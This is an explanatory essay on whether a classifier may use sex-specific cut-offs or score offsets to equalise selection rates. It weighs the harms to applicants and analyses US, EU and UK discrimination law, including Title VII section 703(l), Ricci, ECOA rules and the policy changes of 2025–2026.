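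If the number of places is unlimited, however, the offset takes nothing from David, so he can complain only that it didn't include him. The lender could satisfy him by lowering the cut-off for men to 0.4 as well, but men's selection rate would then rise to 45% and the gap would reopen. An offset can close the gap only if the lender rejects some men with the same scores as women it approves.

Whether a correction counts as levelling down depends on whether people want the label. If a welfare office uses "high earner" as a reason to refuse benefits, raising women's rate means refusing 170 more women, 102 of whom are lower earners. Lowering men's rate would instead spare 170 men a refusal, 51 of whom are lower earners. A policy of only raising women's selection rate would be a bad safeguard for women here, because being selected means being refused benefits.

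Equalising rates can also harm people in both groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated the risk of diabetes from US health survey data on 18,000 patients. Screening takes patients' time and money, and earlier research suggested that it is worthwhile above a risk of about 1.5%. Screening everyone above that cut-off would cover 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients.

Screening the riskiest 85% of each group would equalise the rates, with a cut-off of about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then be screened even though their risk was too low to justify the test, and some Asian patients whose risk did justify it would not be screened. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues conclude that equal rates can leave every group worse off. The example is persuasive because the best cut-off depends on the patient's own interests. It is less relevant to job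 advertisements, which almost anyone would be glad to receive.

### Does selection help the person selected?

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that borrowers benefit from a loan, but defaulting on it brings fees, penalties and damage to their future credit. A correction that gives women more loans may therefore leave some of them worse off.

The same offset, producing the same selection rates, could help women or hurt them, depending on how many of the 170 newly approved women repay. Suppose a borrower gains one unit if she repays her loan and loses *d* units if she defaults. If 119 of the women repay, their total gain is 119 − 51*d*. If only 51 repay, it is 51 − 119*d*. When *d* is 2, the women gain 17 units in total in the first case and lose 187 in the second.

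Even in the better case, 51 women default and end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. They might still have wanted the chance, and an adult who understands the risk is entitled to take it. That argument is weaker if the lender doesn't tell an applicant that she would have failed its usual test, because she may take approval as a sign that she can afford the loan.

A bank sets its usual cut-off with profit in mind, so that cut-off may not be the best one for borrowers. If it is stricter than borrowers' interests require, both women and men just below it would gain from a loan. This is a reason to lower the cut-off for everybody, not only for women.

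Advertisements carry little risk of this kind, and an unsuccessful interview takes only an afternoon. Being hired for a job she can't do is more serious for a woman, especially if she left another job to take it. The case for a lower cut-off is therefore strongest when selection opens an opportunity that people can decline or give up with little harm.

### Help that leaves the cut-offs alone

Some critics prefer open subsidies to any adjustment for fairness. Subsidies would let a lender keep one cut-off for women and men. For example, a government could guarantee loans to people whom banks consider slightly too risky. Taxpayers would then pay for the extra defaults, and everyone could see the cost.

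Hedden makes a similar argument about a charge for driving in a city at rush hour, which reduces traffic but takes a larger share of income from poorer drivers. He would rather keep the charge simple and cut income tax for lower earners than add exemptions, because traffic and inequality are separate problems and the government has a separate tool for each. By the same reasoning, a society that objects to women's lower incomes could act on pay or childcare instead of adjusting a lender's classifier.

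But the person choosing the cut-off usually can't change the tax system. Hedden accepts that separate remedies such as tax changes may be too controversial to adopt, as may different cut-offs for different groups. He thinks there is sometimes good reason to modify the algorithm or stop using it if harm to a disadvantaged group can't be avoided any other way. He also warns that trying to correct injustice through algorithms could provoke a backlash.

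A subsidy doesn't necessarily avoid David's complaint either. If the government guarantees loans for everyone at 0.4, lenders will approve 45% of men and 25% of women, and the gap will grow from 17 to 20 percentage points. If it guarantees them only for women, David is still left out because of his sex.

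## Does discrimination law allow it?

In the United States, an employer or lender that openly sets different cut-offs for women and men usually breaks federal law, and European law is nearly as strict. David's complaint that the classifier rejects him but accepts a woman with the same score is therefore legal as well as moral. The law applies to people who act on the labels, and whether it allows separate cut-offs depends on whether they are hiring, lending, advertising or governing.

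### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected trait such as sex. The motive needn't be hostile. An employer that turns David down because he is a man commits disparate treatment even if it only wants to help women.

Disparate impact arises, whatever the motive, when a practice applied equally to everyone burdens one group more than another without enough justification. The US Supreme Court introduced the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers more often, and neither had much to do with job performance. The appeals court had allowed the requirements because it found no discriminatory purpose, according to the case summary on Justia, a legal website. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision.

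A single cut-off that selects 8% of women and 25% of men could have an unlawful disparate impact. Sex-specific cut-offs remove this difference by making each person's result depend on their sex, which is disparate treatment. An employer can defend a disparate impact by showing a good business reason for the practice, but it has very few defences for deliberately treating women and men differently.

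### Hiring in the United States

The main federal law on hiring is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Section 703(l), added by Congress in 1991, printed in the U.S. Code (2011) and still in force, forbids employers to adjust scores on an employment-related test, "use different cutoff scores", or otherwise change the results because of sex, race, colour, religion or national origin. The ban therefore applies whether an employer describes the correction as an offset to scores or as a different cut-off for each sex.

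Congress was reacting to a practice called race norming. Public employment offices had converted each job-seeker's score on a federal aptitude test into a percentile within that person's racial group. A black applicant who did better than 80% of black test-takers received the same percentile as a white applicant who did better than 80% of white test-takers. This is quantile matching, so the ban covers it as well as the constant offset.

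*Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a set of university course notes, interprets the section as forbidding only adjustments made after the fact solely to remove a difference in results. On that reading, an employer may still take group membership into account if doing so makes predictions more accurate and doesn't widen the difference. The section contains no such exception, and an older ruling weighs against one. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer charged women about 15% more than men for the same monthly pension because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but still found the charge unlawful, since Title VII protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man. An offset for equal selection rates is forbidden on either reading, because it is an after-the-fact adjustment to remove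 a difference in results.

A cleverer defence is that a score computed from an application form isn't a "test", since nobody sat an exam. Title VII doesn't define the word, and elsewhere it uses the wider phrase "employment practice", which suggests Congress meant something narrower here. But section 703(l) refers to "employment related tests", which may well include more than the "professionally developed" ability tests protected by section 703(h). The employer also compares each applicant's score with a pass mark, as it would with an exam. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the point.

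Winning this argument would not help the employer much, because Title VII separately forbids decisions in which sex was a motivating factor. An employer whose software adds 0.15 to a score because the applicant is a woman has made sex a factor in its decision.

Courts allow different standards for men and women in physical tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the FBI required 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees, and a man who had managed 29 sued. A federal appeals court held that employers may set different fitness standards if these reflect physiological differences and are equally hard for both sexes to meet. This ruling would be hard to apply to income scores, because few people would attribute the pay gap between women and men in the 1994 data mainly to physiology.

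Affirmative action is a more promising exception. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a California county promoted a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75. Women held none of the county's 238 skilled craft jobs, and its plan treated sex as one of several considerations when managers chose between qualified candidates. The Supreme Court upheld the promotion. An offset is harder to defend because it decides every close case by the same formula, without anyone comparing the two people. For skilled jobs, the Court also compared the workforce with the number of qualified women available, which wouldn't support equal selection rates if fewer women were qualified. The ruling predates Section 703(l), which Congress added in 1991, although the same act leaves lawful affirmative action unaffected.

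The government no longer encourages employers to rely on *Johnson*. On 30 June 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the vote doesn't reverse *Johnson* or the similar decision on race, *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). Only the Supreme Court or Congress can do that.

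### What a ratio of 0.32 proves

The best-known threshold in this area is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact. Here the women's rate of 8% is only 32% of the men's rate of 25%. To pass, the women's rate would have to rise to 20%, or the men's would have to fall to 10%.

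The agencies also consider how many people are involved. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the 17-point gap is about ten times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. If an employer had only 25 applicants of each sex and selected six men and two women, the ratio would be almost the same, but it could easily be due to chance. When the numbers are large, even a ratio above 0.8 may still count against an employer.

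The rule only guides enforcement, and courts don't have to follow it. Failing it is also just the start of a case. The version of the Guidelines for federal contractors, on the government's eCFR website, treats a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has justified it. Title VII itself sets out three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
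2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An income score would be vulnerable at the second step because it is weak evidence of fitness for a job. Burrows, who once chaired the EEOC, makes the general point in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question for any screening device, including one that uses AI, is whether it measures what the job requires. The alternative at the third step could be a work sample or a better model, but hardly an offset, since section 703(l) forbids the employer to use one. Title VII also does not require employers to give preferential treatment because of a statistical imbalance.

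An employer also cannot keep an unfair test and make up for it by balancing the final numbers. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of the black candidates than of the white ones, and argued that this made up for the exam's unequal results. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the black candidates who had failed were still entitled to a fair exam.

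The most important case for anyone considering an offset is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had set promotion exams for firefighters. On the captains' exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of both black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. Candidates who had done well then sued for disparate treatment and won by five votes to four.

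The Court held that an employer may take race-conscious action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A large statistical difference alone is far from enough, since the employer could still have a defence that the exam is job-related. The majority also relied on section 703(l), reasoning that if an employer can't rescore a test by race, it can't take the more drastic step of discarding the test to get a better racial balance. An appeals court extended *Ricci* to sex in *United States v. Brennan* (2011).

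An employer whose classifier selects 8% of women and 25% of men therefore can't use that ratio alone to justify adjusting scores by sex. It would need strong evidence that it would otherwise lose in court, and even then section 703(l) would probably prohibit the adjustment. It can instead replace the income score with a measure of ability to do the job, which would probably also improve its hiring.

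*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) makes it easier for David to sue. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, claimed that her employer had favoured gay colleagues over her. Lower courts had required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, holding that Title VII protects every individual equally. A man who loses out because women have a lower cut-off now has to prove only what a woman would in the reverse situation.

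### What has changed since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In it, he told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules that rely on such liability, and to review their pending cases and existing court orders. He also asked the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability.

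An order to federal agencies can't repeal a statute. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax explains in *Executive Order on Disparate Impact* that the order had no immediate effect on disparate-impact law. The three steps above remain in Title VII, and rejected applicants can still bring their own cases, but the government is less likely to help them. The agencies have since gone much further than the order.

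On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its approach was unconstitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will base decisions on race to avoid it, and that the government may not push them to do so. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. Selection procedures would count as job-related unless irrational or arbitrary, and applicants would have to prove both that the practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative existed.

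This would greatly weaken a challenge to an income classifier. Under the 1978 Guidelines, an employer that wants to prove statistically that its procedure predicts performance has to document 34 "essential" elements of its study. According to the Justice Department, a practice need only be reasonable, useful or helpful for a valid business purpose, so under the opinion the employer might only have to argue that people with high incomes tend to be capable.

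The opinion doesn't bind courts, and some of its reasoning can be challenged. The law firm Husch Blackwell summarises a response by former agency leaders, who object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. They add that the Supreme Court has long treated the two halves of Title VII as compatible. The opinion's constitutional argument is also less persuasive when the gap is between women and men, because most of it concerns race, which is subject to the strictest constitutional test.

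The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent its proposal to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that a final decision was planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that no final rule had yet appeared. The EEOC says that its action wouldn't affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines. Employers' lawyers would probably still calculate the ratio, because it is simple and a plaintiff's expert can calculate it too.

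Other agencies have followed the same policy. The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact discrimination cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In July 2026, the Education Department stopped treating unintentional differences between groups of students as discrimination, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

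These changes do not make an offset easier to defend. They reduce the legal pressure to close a gap, but treating women and men differently is still banned, and the government now enforces that ban more vigorously.

### Lending in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status in any part of a credit transaction. Under Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) detailed rules for the Act, a lender may not take sex into account in any system for judging whether applicants are creditworthy, so it can use neither an offset nor an ordinary sex column. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor, as long as it doesn't count old age against an applicant, but there is no similar exception for sex.

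A lender would also struggle to apply the offset, because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask for an applicant's sex. Mortgage lenders are the main exception. They must collect this information so that others can check for discrimination, but they may not use it to decide who gets a loan. A credit model built on the Adult columns would face legal problems even without the sex column, because it would score people by marital status and by whether they are a husband or a wife.

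Until 2026, the most promising legal route to a lower cut-off for women was a special-purpose credit programme. ECOA lets lenders set up such programmes for people poorly served by ordinary lending, and a programme could, under certain conditions, require its members to share a characteristic such as sex. A bank that found women entrepreneurs short of credit could have designed a programme for them. The CFPB closed this route in a rule of 22 April 2026. According to its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, creditors may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as the common characteristic.

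The same rule removed the "effects test", Regulation B's name for disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, traces that test to 1977 and describes its removal as part of the programme in the 2025 executive order. The CFPB now says that ECOA doesn't allow disparate-impact claims at all. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may disagree with the bureau. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows these claims.

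At least two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed one in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second. If the challengers win, special-purpose programmes for women could return. The ban on using sex in ordinary credit scoring would stay, because nobody in this dispute is trying to remove it.

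State law can still penalise unequal results. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down in September 2026. In *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, Romero (2026) reports that the lenders say the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. They are describing the same conflict that New Haven faced in *Ricci*. A lender whose only idea is to adjust scores by group does face that conflict, but one that can drop a poor predictor or find a more relevant one has a lawful alternative.

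### Advertising and sales

The advertiser of expensive watches has the most freedom. The federal law on public accommodations, such as hotels and restaurants, doesn't prohibit sex discrimination, and no general federal statute requires a shop to market its goods equally to women and men. Some states are stricter. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985) that businesses may not give women a discount for being women. A watch seller there would need to be careful about using the label to decide who gets a special offer.

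Discrimination laws on jobs, housing and credit also cover advertisements for them. Advertising provides a rare example of the US government asking a company to narrow a gap between the sexes by algorithm. In 2022, the Justice Department accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of discriminating in how it delivered housing advertisements. In the settlement, Meta agreed to build a system that would bring the mix of people who saw a housing advertisement, by sex and estimated race, closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. The settlement sets no legal precedent, and the administration that made it had a very different view of disparate impact from the present one.

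### Public bodies

A government that uses an offset must also satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which doesn't bind private companies. The legal test depends on the trait. If a public body classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the classification to serve a compelling interest and fit it closely. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court used this test to strike down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Harvard is private, but it accepts federal money, and the law governing recipients applies the same standard. The Court objected that the programmes had vague goals, relied on crude racial categories and had no end point.

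Courts apply an intermediate test to classifications by sex. The government must show an important objective and a substantial connection between that objective and the classification, and since *United States v. Virginia* (1996) the justification has had to be "exceedingly persuasive". The Supreme Court established the test in *Craig v. Boren* (1976) and applied it to statistical evidence. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and cited figures showing that police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drink-driving. Although the difference was real and more than tenfold, the Court found it far too weak a reason to restrict every young man.

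The Court has been more willing to uphold rules that compensate women. A former Social Security formula let women exclude more low-earning years from their pension calculations than men could. In *Califano v. Webster* (1977), the justices upheld it as a remedy for the discrimination that had kept women's wages down. This is the closest constitutional precedent for an offset, because the government adjusted an earnings calculation by sex, and by a fixed amount for every woman.

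Five years later, in *Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan* (1982), the Court limited the argument. Mississippi defended a nursing school for women as compensation for discrimination, but women already earned 94% of the state's nursing degrees. A public body has to show that women suffer a disadvantage connected with the benefit it offers. A state business loan programme might be able to show this, but an agency could not do so merely by pointing to unequal selection rates on 1994 survey data.

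The Constitution is a little more permissive of an offset by sex than of one by race, but ordinary statutes may still forbid it. A city that hires firefighters must obey Title VII, including section 703(l), even if the offset would pass the constitutional test.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. A lower cut-off for women treats men less favourably because of their sex, which is direct discrimination even if accurate statistics support it. In insurance, for example, an EU directive had let countries allow different premiums for women and men if accurate data showed that sex affected the risk. After a Belgian consumer group, Test-Achats, challenged this exemption, the Court of Justice of the EU struck it down in 2011, with effect from 21 December 2012. The exemption had no time limit, so it could have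 permanently defeated the directive's aim of equal premiums.

After *Test-Achats*, an insurer can't charge young women less for car insurance even if they have fewer accidents. An offset uses sex to equalise results, not to estimate risk. But if an insurer set its prices using adjusted scores, two customers with the same record would still pay different amounts because of their sex, which the directive forbids.

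In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal applied the general principle to credit. A man had tried to buy building materials online on credit, but the lender's scoring system rejected him. The system gave points for sex, age, native language and place of residence, and he would have received the credit if he had been a woman. The tribunal found that the lender had discriminated and ordered it to stop or face a €100,000 fine. This lender had used sex to predict repayment. One that added points for women to equalise selection rates would have a better motive, but a man refused credit because of his sex would have much the same complaint.

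Employment law allows some preference for women, within limits that the Court of Justice has set. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a rule from the German state of Bremen that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men wherever women made up less than half the staff, because the priority was absolute and unconditional. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia because that rule allowed an exception if reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could prefer a sufficiently qualified woman to a better qualified man.

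These rulings make a fixed offset hard to justify. If Anna and David both score 0.4 and the scores fairly measure their qualifications, an employer could prefer Anna under *Marschall*, but only after considering whether anything about David outweighed her priority. A fixed offset would favour Anna without that step. With realistic scores, it would also select women scoring 0.36 ahead of men scoring 0.45, which looks like the Swedish rule.

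The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 follows the same pattern. Section 159 lets an employer choose the candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group if she is "as qualified as" her rival. The choice must be a proportionate response, and the employer may not have a policy, such as an offset, of always favouring that group.

Employers can't get round this by declaring everyone above a low bar to be equally qualified. In one recruitment round, Cheshire Police treated all 127 candidates who had passed the interview as equally qualified, then favoured some groups among them. In 2019, an employment tribunal upheld a claim by a white heterosexual man whom the force had rejected, because the candidates were not equally qualified.

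Section 158, which is more flexible, allows UK lenders and other service providers to take proportionate steps to overcome a disadvantage or meet different needs. A bank could safely use it to run workshops for women starting businesses. A lower credit cut-off for women would be much riskier, because the bank would need evidence that women's disadvantage justified it and that a milder measure wouldn't be enough.

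The EU's AI Act doesn't change these limits. It will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, to look for harmful biases in their data and take measures against them. The Act also permits them to process sensitive data, such as race or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sex isn't classed as sensitive data, so developers can usually compare selection rates for women and men under ordinary data-protection rules, but being allowed to make that comparison doesn't entitle them to apply different cut-offs afterwards.

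### Is every corrective use of a protected trait unlawful?

US legal scholars disagree about whether developers may use a protected trait to correct an algorithm. Most of the debate concerns race. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent treats a method that uses race to improve fairness as a form of affirmative action. He concludes that both Title VII and the Constitution leave some room for it. His argument about employment depends on rulings such as *Johnson*.

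In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues that this concedes too much. She thinks many corrections need no special defence, because a developer who repairs a model that underrates black applicants is removing discrimination, not granting a preference. The Court in *Ricci* gave her view some support when it said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to offer a fair opportunity to people of every race. New Haven's mistake was to change course after seeing the results.

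Hellman's position is closer to Kim's. She argues that the law doesn't forbid every use of a protected trait in an algorithm, which leaves room for the more accurate models she favours. A Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), partly supports her. The defendant objected that COMPAS had taken his sex into account, and the state's Supreme Court allowed it because it made the predictions more accurate. But his claim was about due process in sentencing, and under *Manhart* an employer couldn't justify using sex on the grounds that it improves accuracy.

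Even if all three scholars are right, their arguments offer little support for equalising selection rates with an offset. Kim's argument works best for choices about data and design, and Hellman's for making scores more accurate. An offset is applied after the model has produced its scores, and it makes calibrated scores less accurate. That leaves Bent's defence, which has weakened since he wrote because the Harvard case, *Ames* and the EEOC's withdrawal of its guidelines all came later. The Office of Legal Counsel also suggests that the Supreme Court might not uphold *Weber* and *Johnson* if it reconsidered them.

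Correcting a proven error in the scores is easier to defend legally. Suppose an employer finds that its model underrates women because the training data recorded their part-time experience badly. The employer can correct the records and retrain the model, which then applies the same rule to every applicant. Adding a constant to women's scores might have a similar effect on the results but, unlike retraining, it is the kind of adjustment that section 703(l) describes.

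### Are sex-blind methods safer?

A sex-blind method has a clear legal advantage because it gives a woman and a man with identical records the same label. David therefore can't show that he would have succeeded if the form had said "female". The method also applies the same cut-off to both sexes, so a court wouldn't find a second one. It closes the gap through features associated with sex, which reduces accuracy as described earlier, but an employer may accept that loss for a stronger defence.

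The protection is incomplete because courts also look at why someone adopted a neutral rule. In the leading case, *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that gave military veterans priority for state jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court found that legislators had adopted the rule in spite of its effect on women, not because of it. A developer who trains a model with a penalty for unequal selection rates can't easily make the same claim, because the effect on women and men is the reason for the penalty, and the code and emails will show that.

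The Office of Legal Counsel holds that a neutral action intended to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination against the group that loses by it. The Supreme Court was more permissive in *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, where it said that authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools. The two positions can hardly both apply to a sex-blind classifier, and a company choosing such a classifier today has to guess which position will prevail.

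A case from Maryland may reduce the uncertainty. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes how Montgomery County chooses pupils for four selective schools. Pupils qualify for a lottery by test score, and the qualifying score is higher for those from richer schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated. This amounts to a group-specific cut-off based on a school's wealth rather than race. Parents say that the county designed the policy to admit more black and Latino children at the expense of Asian American ones.

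Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. By the same reasoning, a man would have little ground to challenge a sex-blind method that selected men and women at equal rates, since men would not be under-represented among those selected. On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether people who say that a neutral policy targeted them must show this kind of disproportionate harm. If it sides with the parents, someone in David's position could challenge a public body's sex-blind classifier by showing what its designers intended, even if the selection rates were equal.
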